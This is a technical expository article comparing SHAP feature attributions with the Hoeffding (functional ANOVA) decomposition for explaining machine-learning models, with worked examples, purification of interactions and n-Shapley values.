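# Hoeffding decomposition and SHAP as explanations of models with continuous inputs

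## Shapley values, SHAP and the Hoeffding decomposition

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and the Hoeffding decomposition are two ways to explain a function of several variables, such as a trained machine-learning model. For each output, SHAP gives every input variable, or feature, a score, and the scores add up to the difference between that output and the model's average output. The Hoeffding decomposition, also called functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), writes the whole function as a sum of functions of one feature, functions of two features, and so on, up to a function of all the features.

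SHAP comes from explainable machine learning, while the Hoeffding decomposition has mainly been used in sensitivity analysis, the study of which inputs drive the output of a simulation. Hu and Wang (2023) point out in *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* that banks have to give reasons when they decline a credit application, and the raw weights of a neural network are no use to a rejected applicant. Machine-learning models are quick to evaluate but often have hundreds or thousands of features, whereas simulations in physics and engineering can take a long time to run but have few inputs (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026, *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*). The mathematics of the two methods still overlaps a good deal. Researchers disagree about whether the decomposition keeps something about a neural network that SHAP loses, and much of that disagreement is about definitions.

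In what follows the model f is a fixed, trained function that takes d real-valued features and returns one number. X stands for a random input drawn from the data, and x for the particular input under study. One very small model will serve as an example throughout:

f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂

Its two features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and x₂ only strengthens or weakens the effect of x₁. (Hu and Wang use a slightly larger version in which every feature also appears in a term of its own.) The output at (1, 1) is 2 and the average output is 0, so an explanation of this output has to account for a difference of 2.

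### The Shapley value

The scores in SHAP come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper "A Value for n-Person Games" dealt with how a group should divide what its members have earned together. A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v. For every coalition S (a subset of the players), v(S) is the amount its members can obtain without the others.

Acharya and de Raaij (2026) use the example of a three-party parliament in their Harvard lecture notes, *Feature Attribution*. One party has two seats and the others have one each, and a bill needs three votes. Let v(S) be 1 if the parties in S can pass the bill by themselves and 0 if they cannot. The parties join the coalition one at a time, and the party that turns a losing coalition into a winning one gets the whole credit of 1. The large party is decisive in four of the six possible orders and each small party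 in one, so the large party, with half the seats, gets an average credit of 2/3, and each small party gets 1/6.

That average is the Shapley value. Written out for player i, it reads:

φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S arrive before player i. The second is what i adds on joining S. The formula averages over orders because, as Acharya and de Raaij explain, this makes every size of coalition equally likely, whereas a plain average over coalitions would put nearly all the weight on those containing about half the players.

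The usual case for the formula is that no other rule satisfies four axioms.

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), with nothing left over.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same score.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's score in it is the sum of that player's scores in the two, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies the scores by the same constant. Many authors ask only for the first half and call it additivity.

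Shapley originally used three axioms. According to Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the original efficiency axiom applies to any set T of players such that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every set S of players, and it requires the members of T to share exactly v(T). The null player axiom follows because adding to T a player who contributes nothing leaves the total unchanged, so that player's share must be zero.

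### SHAP

To turn a prediction into a game, take the features as the players and let v(S) be what the model would be expected to output if only the features in S were known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave this construction the name SHAP. Others had already applied Shapley values to individual predictions. The novelty in Lundberg and Lee was to show that six existing methods share one form. Each gives every feature a switch z_i, equal to 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is missing, and approximates the model by

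g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

Lundberg and Lee then require g to meet three conditions. The first, local accuracy, is that g returns f(x) when every switch is on. The second is that a feature missing from the input gets a score of zero. The third, consistency, is that a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the setting of the other switches. Only the Shapley values meet all three conditions. The proof uses a characterization of the Shapley value that H. P. Young published in 1985.

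All of this presupposes a value for v(S), and there is a practical obstacle. A neural network needs a number in every input slot; it has no setting for "unknown". Something has to fill the gaps, and two fillings dominate the literature. The interventional value function keeps the features in S at their values in x and averages over the remaining features, written S̄, as if they had nothing to do with those values:

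v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_S̄) ]

The conditional value function averages over the remaining features as they are distributed among inputs that agree with x on S:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The source of the replacement values is called the baseline. It can be a distribution, as in the interventional formula, or a single reference point such as the average input. The conditional version instead averages over inputs that match x on S. In a table of categorical data, these are the rows with the same values on S. Two continuous measurements almost never match exactly, so for continuous features the average becomes an integral against a conditional density. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses this form. In both the interventional and conditional versions, v(∅) is the average output E[f(X)] and v of all the features is f(x).

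Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version. To make it computable, they then assume that the features are independent, which gives the interventional version. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. For a particular model, however, they may agree by coincidence. Features in real data usually depend on one another, and researchers disagree about which version is right. The features in the example are independent, so the two versions agree there.

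The example has four coalitions. With nothing known, the expected output is 0. Knowing x₁ alone gives x₁, because x₂ averages to 0 and takes the product with it. Knowing x₂ alone gives 0, because every term contains x₁. Knowing both gives x₁ + x₁x₂. If x₁ arrives first it adds x₁; if it arrives second it adds x₁ + x₁x₂. Feature x₂ adds nothing when it arrives first and x₁x₂ when it arrives second. The averages over the two orders are

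φ₁(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂/2 and φ₂(x) = x₁x₂/2

and at the input (1, 1) the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2 as efficiency requires.

At (1, 1), the switch form is g(z) = 1.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, which only approximates the game. It correctly returns 2 with both switches on and 0 with both off, but it returns 1.5 instead of 1 with only the first on, and 0.5 instead of 0 with only the second on. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among all functions of this form that are exact at the two extremes, the one with the Shapley scores as coefficients minimizes a particular weighted sum of squared errors over the coalitions in between. In a game with two features, the two intermediate coalitions carry equal weight, so g is off by 0.5 on both.

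Computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating all 2^d coalitions of d features, more than a billion for 30 features, so commonly used software evaluates a sample of them.

### The Hoeffding decomposition for independent features

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948, five years before Shapley's paper. It applies to any function with finite variance, and in its classical form it requires independent features. It writes

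f(x) = Σ over all S of f_S(x)

where each component f_S depends only on the features in S. If S has one member, f_S is a main effect; if S has more, f_S is an interaction. The component for the empty set is a constant, the average output.

Plenty of sums have that shape. One could write the example as (x₁ + 5x₂) + (x₁x₂ − 5x₂), with a main effect of 5x₂ that the interaction then takes back. Hoeffding's choice rules this out by a fixed recipe. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, state it as an alternating sum of conditional expectations:

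f_S(x) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · E[ f(X) | X_T = x_T ]

For a single feature, this is the expected output given that feature, minus the overall average. For a pair, it is the expected output given both features, minus the expected output given each one, plus the overall average, because the two subtractions removed it twice. In general, it is the best prediction of f from the features in S, minus everything that smaller sets of those features already account for.

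For x₁ + x₁x₂ the calculation gives the following.

| Set S | Expected output given S | Component f_S | Variance of f_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | x₁ | x₁ | 1 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | x₁ + x₁x₂ | x₁x₂ | 1 |

The components are unique because any two of them are orthogonal, meaning that their product has expectation zero. To see why they are orthogonal, note that when the features are independent, averaging f_S over any one of its own features gives zero. This is because the terms of the alternating sum cancel in pairs. For every set T without feature i, the terms for T and T ∪ {i} have opposite signs, and averaging over feature i makes them equal in magnitude. If S and T are different sets, one of them contains a feature that the other lacks, so averaging f_S · f_T over that feature gives zero. In the example, E[x₁ · x₁x₂] = E[x₁²] · E[x₂] = 0. The rejected alternative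 is not orthogonal, since x₁x₂ − 5x₂ is clearly correlated with x₂.

Because the components are orthogonal, their variances add up to the variance of f. In the example, the total variance of 2 is made up of 1 from the main effect of x₁ and 1 from the interaction. Sensitivity analysts use these variances to rank inputs. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, describe the two standard measures, which go back to Ilya Sobol'. The lower Sobol' index of a feature is the variance of its main effect alone, and the upper index is the summed variance of every component that involves the feature. In the example, x₁ has a lower index of 1 and an upper index of 2, while x₂ has a lower index of 0 and an upper index of 1, so the lower index alone misses the effect x₂ has through the interaction.

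The components depend on the distribution of the features as well as on the formula for f. If f = x₁ + x₁x₂ stays the same but x₂ has mean 1 instead of 0, the main effect of x₁ becomes 2x₁, the expected output given x₁, and the interaction becomes x₁(x₂ − 1). The SHAP scores at (1, 1) change to 2 and 0, because x₂ equals its mean there.

### Dividends and the equal split

A third notion connects the two constructions. The dividend of a coalition, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1963, is what the coalition produces beyond everything that its smaller sub-coalitions produce:

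m(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

Mathematicians call this operation the Möbius transform. It loses no information, because v(S) is the sum of the dividends of all subsets of S. In the parliament, each pair of the large party and a small one has a dividend of 1, because it can pass the bill. All three parties together have a dividend of −1, because the dividends of the two pairs already add up to 2, while the value of the full parliament is only 1.

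Shapley scores divide each set's dividend equally among its members. When players arrive in random order, the dividend of a set S is added when its last member arrives. Each member is equally likely to be last, so each receives m(S)/|S| on average. This gives the large party 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 and each small party 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, as before.

The same reasoning shows why only one rule satisfies the axioms. In a game where only one set T has a nonzero dividend, players outside T add nothing, so they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and by efficiency those scores add up to the dividend. Every game is a sum of such games, so linearity determines the scores in every game.

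Now compare the formula for a dividend with the formula for a Hoeffding component. Put the conditional value function in place of v and the two are identical. With independent features, therefore, the component f_S evaluated at x is the dividend of S in the SHAP game at x, and the equal split becomes

φ_i(x) = Σ over sets S containing i of f_S(x) / |S|

A feature's Shapley value is the sum of its main effect, half of every two-way interaction it takes part in, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on. For three features, Herren and colleagues derive φ₁ = f₁ + (f₁₂ + f₁₃)/2 + f₁₂₃/3 term by term from the Shapley formula. In the running example, the first feature gets x₁ and half of x₁x₂, and the second gets the other half of x₁x₂.

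Dividends exist for every game, whatever the distribution of the features, and the Shapley value always splits them equally. But they are also the orthogonal components of a Hoeffding decomposition only when the features are independent. Herren and colleagues mention in a footnote that earlier versions of their manuscript had not made this difference clear.

Art Owen first proved an identity of this kind in 2014, for variance rather than for single predictions. In Owen's game, v(S) is the part of the variance of f, over the whole distribution of inputs, that the features in S explain. A feature's Shapley value is then the sum of the variances of its components, each divided by the number of features in that component. Owen and Prieur restate the theorem and conclude that a feature's Shapley value always lies between its two Sobol' indices. In the example, the Shapley values are 1.5 for x₁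 (between 1 and 2) and 0.5 for x₂ (between 0 and 1). They match the SHAP scores at the input (1, 1) only because both components equal 1 there and also have variance 1. The averages of the squared SHAP scores are different, at 1.25 and 0.25.

### Attributions, attribution functions and components

Discussions of SHAP often conflate three objects. The first is the pointwise attribution, the list of d scores for one input. Sarpong and Commey define feature attribution this way, as a vector that distributes credit for a single prediction. In the example, the attribution is (1.5, 0.5) at the input (1, 1) and (0.5, −0.5) at (1, −1), so the first feature's score drops by 1 even though x₁ stays the same.

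A single feature's score, viewed as a function of the input, is called an attribution function. Here it is φ₁(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂/2, which depends on the whole input and not just on x₁. Statisticians have begun to study such functions in their own right. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) calls this function the SHAP curve and shows how to estimate summaries of it, such as the average size of a feature's score, with valid confidence intervals.

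Components, unlike attribution functions, keep main effects and interactions separate. The main effect f₁ = x₁ depends only on x₁, and the interaction between the two features has its own term, x₁x₂. The attribution function φ₁ mixes the two, while φ₂ is half the interaction, since the second feature has no main effect. If f is a sum of functions of single features, then under independence φ_i(x) equals f_i(x) for every feature, because there are no interactions to share out.

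"Model structure" also has several meanings, and whether an explanation preserves it depends on which meaning is used. Two neural networks that compute the same f have the same structure in all of these senses, even if their layers and weights differ.

The phrase can refer to which features f uses. The example uses both, even though x₂ has no main effect. The phrase can also refer to whether f is additive, which the example is not, or to which features interact and in how large a group. Hu and Wang define the order of a model as the size of its largest interaction, so the example has order 2. An ensemble of decision trees with at most four splits along any path has order at most 4. Hu and Wang prove that if a model has order 2, four evaluations of the value function are enough to compute a feature's SHAP score exactly, however many features there are.

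The last meaning is the shape of each component, that is, whether an effect is linear, levels off, or reverses beyond some threshold. The model x₁³ + x₁³x₂ has the same features, order and distance from additivity as the example, but its components have different shapes from the example's.

Generalized additive models (GAMs) make all of this visible by design. A GAM is a sum of functions of single features, each of which can be plotted as a curve. A GAM of order n also allows interactions of up to n features. According to Ferrere and colleagues, such a model keeps only a small set of the terms in a full functional ANOVA, and the popular second-order version adds selected pairs of features to the main effects.

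## The case for explaining the whole function

Supporters of functional decomposition object that too many different models can produce the same SHAP scores. The running example, x₁ + x₁x₂, and the additive model 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ both have an average output of 0. At the input (1, 1), both return 2, with scores of 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. But if x₂ then drops from 1 to −1, the first model's output falls to 0 and the second's falls only to 1. A loan applicant therefore could not tell from the scores how changing one feature would affect the output.

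Such pairs are easy to construct. Take any model with independent features and any input x at which no feature equals its mean μ_i, and define a linear model g of a second input t:

g(t) = E[f(X)] + Σ over i of φ_i(x) · (t_i − μ_i) / (x_i − μ_i)

At t = x every fraction equals 1, so g returns f(x) and feature i gets the score φ_i(x), as in the original model. So for almost every prediction, some linear model gives the same output with the same scores, and we cannot tell from one list of scores whether a model has interactions.

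Contributions can also cancel inside a score. The model x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ returns 0 at (1, 1, 1), and the scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 0, 0.5 and −0.5. Feature x₁ scores 0 because it receives 0.5 from the first term and −0.5 from the second. Yet x₁ sets how strongly the output reacts to the other two features. Changing x₁ alone has no effect while x₂ and x₃ are equal, which could justify the zero, but if x₂ rises to 2, the output becomes x₁.

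That defense does not work for an example from Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*. Their model is x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, and the two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. At (1, −0.7) the interventional score of x₁ is exactly 0, yet lowering x₁ from 1 to 0 raises the output from −1.1 to −0.7. The score is 0 because the main effect of x₁ contributes 0.4 and its half of the interaction contributes −0.4. The same thing happens at (1, −1) when the features are independent, so correlation is not the cause.

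Analysts often rank features by the average size of their SHAP scores over many inputs, but this does not undo the cancellation, which happens within each score before averaging. Hiabu and colleagues compared this ranking with separate averages for each component on boosted trees, using the function x₁ + x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₂x₃x₄. SHAP ranked x₁ and x₃ as equally important, ahead of x₂ and x₄. The separate averages showed that x₁ acts alone, x₂ and x₄ act only through interactions, and x₃ does both.

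Hiabu and colleagues call an explanation global if each effect depends only on the features it concerns. Two applicants with the same income then get the same main effect of income, even if their other features differ. SHAP is local in this sense, because the score for income can change when any other feature changes.

### What the components keep

With independent features, the Hoeffding decomposition provably keeps three kinds of model structure: which features f uses, whether it is additive, and its order.

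If f does not use feature i, learning the feature's value never changes the expected output, so E[f(X) | X_T] is the same for T and T ∪ {i}. For any S containing i, the terms of the alternating sum then cancel in pairs, as in the proof of orthogonality, so f_S is zero and the feature appears nowhere in the decomposition. This argument needs independence, since otherwise feature i could carry information about features that f does use. Conversely, f is the sum of its components, so if none of them involves feature i, neither does f.

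Suppose f has order k, so it is a sum of pieces that each use at most k features. Because the alternating sum is linear, we can apply the recipe to each piece and add the results to get f_S. If S has more than k features, each piece leaves out at least one of them, so by the previous argument it contributes nothing and f_S is zero. Hiabu and colleagues rely on the same cancellation in their proofs.

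An additive model is the case k = 1, and here each curve also keeps its shape. If f(x) = c + Σ g_i(x_i), the main effect of feature i is g_i(x_i) minus its average, which only moves the curve up or down. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* that categorical features the model does not use get coefficients of zero, a counterpart of the first result.

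SHAP also has some of these properties. An unused feature scores zero at every input, and in an additive model the scores are the main effects. But we cannot infer the model from the scores at one input.

Hiabu and colleagues illustrate the difference with boosted trees that predict bicycle rentals from the hour, the weather and the type of day. The SHAP scores for a given hour varied from case to case, so a plot of them was a cloud of points. The main effect of the hour was a clear curve with peaks at the morning and afternoon commutes. Like x₂ in the running example, the working-day feature had no main effect but interacted strongly with another feature, in this case the hour. On working days people rented more bicycles in the morning and fewer at night and around noon. The model also had a three-way interaction, in which the combined effect of hour and temperature was stronger on days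 off.

### Scores at every input

The obvious reply is that nobody has to stop at one input. Efficiency holds everywhere, so

f(x) = E[f(X)] + φ₁(x) + … + φ_d(x)

for every x. Anyone who knows all d attribution functions and the average output knows f itself, and with it every aspect of its structure. The two models that collided at (1, 1) come apart at (1, −1), where x₁ + x₁x₂ has scores of 0.5 and −0.5 and the additive model has 1.5 and −0.5.

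We can also recover the components from the attribution functions. With independent features, averaging φ_i over all the other features leaves the main effect f_i, because every interaction averages to zero. In the example, averaging x₁ + x₁x₂/2 over x₂ gives x₁. We can also tell whether f is additive, because with independent features it is additive exactly when each attribution function varies only with its own feature.

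So the attribution functions lose no information, but they don't display the model's structure, since φ₁ still depends on x₂. Analysts usually plot a feature's scores against its values. An interaction appears in this scatter plot as vertical spread, but the spread doesn't show which other feature is involved. For example, suppose four independent features have the same distribution with mean zero, and one model is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ while another is x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. In both models each feature's score is half the product of that feature and one other, so all four scatter plots look the same even though different pairs interact. Coloring the points by a second feature would distinguish the models if the analyst picked the right feature, but a three-way interaction would need more than one color scale.

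Hiabu and colleagues make two objections to plotting the scores. The first is that a plot doesn't help someone who has received a misleading score. That seems right, but it is only an objection to giving people single scores. The second is that when features are correlated, two models can agree on every input that occurs in the data and still have different interventional scores, because the scores average over combinations of values that never occur. But this objection also applies to their own components, which come from the same averages.

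An explanation can therefore lose information in two separate ways, by looking at only a single input and by merging interactions into a total for each feature. The running example shows both.

| | At (1, 1) only | At every input |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.5 and 0.5, the same as for an additive model | x₁ + x₁x₂/2 and x₁x₂/2, which determine f but mix main effects with the interaction |
| Components | Main effect of x₁: 1; interaction: 1 | x₁ and x₁x₂, which determine f and keep the effects apart |

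Knowing the components at a single input is not enough either. If x₁ is distributed symmetrically around 0, the model x₁³ + x₁³x₂ also has a main effect of 1 and an interaction of 1 at (1, 1). A reader can tell from these values that the features interact at that input, but not what shape the effects have.

The partial dependence plot, an older display, avoids the mixing by leaving interactions out. It shows the average output for each value of one feature, with the other features varying as they do in the data, which amounts to the main effect plus a constant. In the running example, the plot for x₂ is a flat line. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) concludes that neither these plots nor SHAP values fully capture a function, and recommends estimating the whole decomposition. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan,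 Hooker and colleagues (2018) compared four methods that explain a non-additive model by additive terms, including partial dependence and a global version of Shapley explanations. The methods treated the non-additive part of the model differently, so different methods can give different curves for "the effect of income" in the same model.

### Components first, scores second

Ko (2025) argues in *STRIDE* that a single number per feature can show which features matter but not how they work together. STRIDE estimates the components first. It starts from kernels, functions that measure how similar two inputs are on a given set of features, and subtracts from each kernel everything that smaller sets of those features already cover. What remains averages to zero over each of its features, as a Hoeffding component does. STRIDE then fits the model's output as a combination of these adjusted kernels.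 Adding up the components with weights 1/|S| still gives a score for each feature. The construction assumes independent features.

Separate components also make it possible to run experiments that can't be run with scores. Ko removed the most influential pairwise interaction from a random forest trained on California house prices, and the share of variance that the forest explained on test data fell by 0.023. This drop is evidence that the interaction improves the forest's predictions, but it is small, so it is weaker evidence for Ko's conclusion that the interaction is essential to the model. Ko ran the tests only on random forests, and features such as latitude and longitude in California are far from independent.

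Hiabu and colleagues used the same idea to remove a protected attribute from a model. They simulated salaries for men who worked 40 hours a week on average and women who worked 30. Each hour added one unit of salary, and being male added 20. The trained model predicted a median gap of 29.79 units between men and women. Retraining without the sex feature left the gap unchanged, because a person's sex could almost be determined from their hours. Dropping every component that involved sex reduced the gap to 10.57, close to the 10 units that hours alone account for. Averaging the trained model over sex for each number of hours gives the same predictions, so the task does not require a full decomposition, but the decomposition shows which effects the averaging removes.

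### Why a main effect needs a definition

All of this assumes that "the main effect of x₁" refers to something definite. By itself, the phrase does not. For any number c,

x₁ + x₁x₂ = (1 + c)x₁ + x₁(x₂ − c)

The right-hand side is also a function of x₁ plus a function of both features. With c = 0, the main effect is x₁. With c = −1, there is no main effect, and the interaction accounts for the whole output. With c = −2, the main effect is −x₁, which suggests that raising x₁ lowers the output, even though the predictions are identical in all three cases.

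Hoeffding's components average to zero over each of their features separately. Requiring only that each term average to zero overall is not enough, because x₁(x₂ − c) does so for every c when x₁ and x₂ are independent and have mean 0. Averaging this term over x₂ alone gives −cx₁, which is zero for all x₁ only if c = 0.

In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) call an interaction pure if no smaller set of features can account for any of it, and they call making interactions pure purification. Their method works on models such as decision trees, whose output is constant within each cell of a grid, so an interaction between two features can be stored as a table. The algorithm subtracts each row's average from that row and adds it to the main effect of the corresponding feature. It does the same with the columns, and repeats both steps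 until every row and column average is zero. It starts with the interactions that involve the most features, because the averages it subtracts from them are added to interactions with fewer features, which must then be purified too. Finally, it moves the averages of the main effects into the constant.

The logical operation AND makes a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and let the output be 1 only when both are 1. At first the whole function sits in the interaction table:

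| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rows average 0 and 0.5. After subtracting these, the columns average −0.25 and 0.25, and subtracting those leaves the pure interaction:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| x₁ = 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Applying the same steps to OR, which outputs 1 when at least one feature is 1, gives this table with every sign reversed. The main effects are the same as those of AND. AND and OR therefore share one interaction pattern, even though they look like different kinds of interaction. It is the pattern of exclusive or (XOR), whose output depends on whether the two features differ.

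On real data, the choice of form changed what the models appeared to have learned. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees with pairwise interactions on California house prices, and the raw interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this anomaly, which came from the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas. They also trained models to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score of reoffending risk that guides bail decisions in the United States. Many raw main effects from boosted trees had the opposite sign from those of other additive models, while the purified main effects agreed with the other models much better. An auditor who saw only the raw terms could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which characteristics raise the score.

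This problem affects models written as a sum of terms, such as GAMs with interactions. A neural network has no such terms to misread. SHAP is also unaffected, because it depends only on f's outputs, which don't change when f is rewritten. Purification therefore shows what a decomposition must specify before its plots can be interpreted, but it is not by itself an argument against SHAP.

That specification includes the distribution of the features. According to *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026), a functional decomposition is not unique without it. Lengerich and colleagues found that the strength of the COMPAS main effects varied with the distribution they used. When features depend on one another, the analyst must also choose how to define a component.

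Whether a model has interactions also depends on the scale of its output. The product x₁x₂ of two positive features has an interaction, but its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, has none. Lengerich and colleagues present this as an old puzzle that the definition settles, since purification correctly finds no interaction in the logarithm. So a classifier's probability and its log-odds can differ in interaction order, even though each determines the other.

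### The price of completeness

A full decomposition has up to 2^d components, as many as the SHAP game has coalitions. With 30 features, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. When the features are continuous, each component is a function that takes several numbers to describe. Ferrere and colleagues' estimator for continuous inputs builds these components from polynomials. With five polynomials per feature, the main effects and pairs of 30 features require about 11,000 coefficients, and adding the triples raises the total to more than half a million.

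Some models take less computation to decompose because they split into small pieces. Hiabu and colleagues describe an ensemble of two trees, one using features 1 and 2 and the other using features 3, 4 and 5. Decomposing each tree separately takes 10 averages, whereas decomposing the ensemble as one function of five features takes 31. A typical neural network does not split this way, and they consider its complete decomposition computationally infeasible when there are many features.

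The usual remedy is to stop at low order, most often at pairs, which people can still plot. Ferrere and colleagues appeal to two rules of thumb: main effects and low-order interactions usually account for most of an output, and a simpler effect is preferable to a more complicated one that explains the data equally well. In their experiments on tabular data, main effects and pairs reproduced most of the fitted models' output. Orthogonality also helps, because with independent features the components up to order k sum to the order-k function closest to f in mean squared error, and dropping the higher-order components does not change the rest.

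How good that approximation is depends on the model. For x₁ + x₁x₂, the best additive approximation is x₁, which misses half the variance, while a decomposition up to pairs is exact. For x₁x₂x₃, with independent features of mean 0, every main effect and every pair is zero, so a decomposition that stops at pairs is zero everywhere. SHAP would give each feature a third of the product, and those scores would still add up to the prediction. The terms of a truncated decomposition are not guaranteed to add up to the prediction, and they can miss a feature that the complete decomposition would have shown.

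A full decomposition can also be hard for readers to use. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, work with statistical models that have the functional ANOVA built in, so every component is available from the start. They warn that finding a feature's overall contribution among so many interactions can become "cognitively intractable", and compare it to reading a random forest tree by tree. They therefore compute Shapley scores from the components. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show that scores can be computed from the components of any functional decomposition.

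## The case that SHAP is already a functional decomposition

Some researchers see SHAP and functional decomposition as one explanation at two levels of detail, because SHAP scores are sums of components. The equal-split formula supports this view, but it links SHAP to the Hoeffding decomposition only when the features are independent. Bordt and von Luxburg's *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* removes this restriction by letting the value function define the decomposition. SHAP then splits each component equally among the features it involves, whatever the distribution of the features, but the decomposition is not always Hoeffding's.

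### From a value function to a decomposition and back

So far v(S) has belonged to one fixed input. Now let the input vary and write v(x; S). Bordt and von Luxburg call a value function subset-compliant if it meets two conditions:

- With all features known, v returns the model's output f(x).
- v(x; S) depends only on the values of the features in S.

The interventional and conditional value functions meet both conditions. A value function that measures the model's error instead of its output breaks the first. One that shifts each missing feature slightly up or down from its actual value breaks the second, because v still depends on features that are supposed to be missing.

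The dividends of any subset-compliant value function v form a functional decomposition of f. At a point x, the dividend of a feature set S is an alternating sum of v(x; T) over the subsets T of S. Each term depends only on features in S, so the dividend does too, and it can serve as a component f_S. The dividends of all the sets add up to v with every feature known, which is f(x). Bordt and von Luxburg call this decomposition the Shapley-GAM, because any function can be written this way as a GAM, if necessary one of order d.

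The reverse also works. Start from any functional decomposition, with components g_S, and define

v(x; S) = Σ over L ⊆ S of g_L(x)

This value function is subset-compliant, and its dividends are the original components because inclusion-exclusion undoes the summing. Subset-compliant value functions and functional decompositions are therefore in one-to-one correspondence.

The decomposition that Hoeffding's recipe rejected, (x₁ + 5x₂) + (x₁x₂ − 5x₂), also has its own value function. Knowing x₂ alone is now worth 5x₂, where before it was worth nothing. Splitting the interaction equally gives

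φ₁(x) = x₁ + (x₁x₂ − 5x₂)/2 and φ₂(x) = 5x₂ + (x₁x₂ − 5x₂)/2

At (1, 1) the scores are −1 and 3, compared with 1.5 and 0.5 for SHAP. Both pairs sum to 2, and each pair is the correct set of Shapley values for its own game.

One could therefore define SHAP without game theory, by choosing a functional decomposition and dividing each interaction equally among its features. Bordt and von Luxburg trace the equal-split formula for a single game to a 1997 paper by Michel Grabisch, two decades before SHAP. They list three later rediscoveries, including one by Herren and colleagues and one by Hiabu and colleagues.

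Hiabu and colleagues also found a direct condition that picks out the decomposition behind interventional SHAP. Choose any nonempty set S of features, add up all the components that involve at least one of them, and average the sum over the features in S. The result must be zero for every choice of S. Exactly one decomposition of f satisfies this. Suppose the two features of the running example have correlation ρ. The components are then

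- constant: ρ
- main effect of x₁: x₁ − ρ
- main effect of x₂: −ρ
- interaction: x₁x₂ + ρ

Averaged over x₁, the main effect of x₁ is −ρ and the interaction is ρ, so they cancel as required. In the Hoeffding decomposition, every component averages to zero by itself over each of its own features. The two decompositions coincide when ρ = 0.

Adding up the same components over all subsets of S gives the partial dependence function of S, which is also the interventional value function. An interventional SHAP score therefore combines the values of many partial dependence functions at x.

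This correspondence also holds for decompositions that reveal little about the model. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) describes a trivial decomposition that puts the whole of f into the interaction of all d features and sets every other component to zero. Every feature then gets a Shapley score of f(x)/d. In the running example, both features would score 1 at (1, 1). These scores also summarize a functional decomposition, but they contain no information about the model except its output. The correspondence alone therefore doesn't show how much of the model's structure SHAP reflects, which depends on the decomposition behind it.

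### Between SHAP and the full decomposition

Bordt and von Luxburg connect the two kinds of explanation with n-Shapley values, which score every group of up to n features. These are the SHAP scores at n = 1, the Shapley interaction values (an earlier extension of SHAP to pairs) at n = 2, and the components of the full decomposition at n = d, where d is the number of features. A model with ten features has 10 scores at n = 1, 55 at n = 2 and 1,023 at n = 10.

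The construction starts from a raw interaction score for each group of features. This score is the sum of the group's own component, half of every component that involves the group and one other feature, a third of every component that involves the group and two other features, and so on. For a single feature, the raw score is the SHAP score. At order n, each group of n features receives its raw score. Smaller groups keep their scores from order n − 1, plus a correction that prevents double counting. The correction is the sum of the raw scores of all n-feature groups that contain the smaller group, multiplied by a Bernoulli number, which is −1/2 if the smaller group has n − 1 features and 1/6 if it has n − 2. With these multipliers, the scores at every order still add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output.

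In the running example, the pair has a raw score of x₁x₂. Moving from n = 1 to n = 2 subtracts half of this from each feature's score. The result is already the full decomposition, with x₁ for the first feature, 0 for the second and x₁x₂ for the pair.

The model x₁x₂x₃, with independent features of mean 0, needs one more step. The table gives its scores as multiples of x₁x₂x₃.

| Order n | Each feature | Each pair | All three |
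|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | none | none |
| 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | none |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

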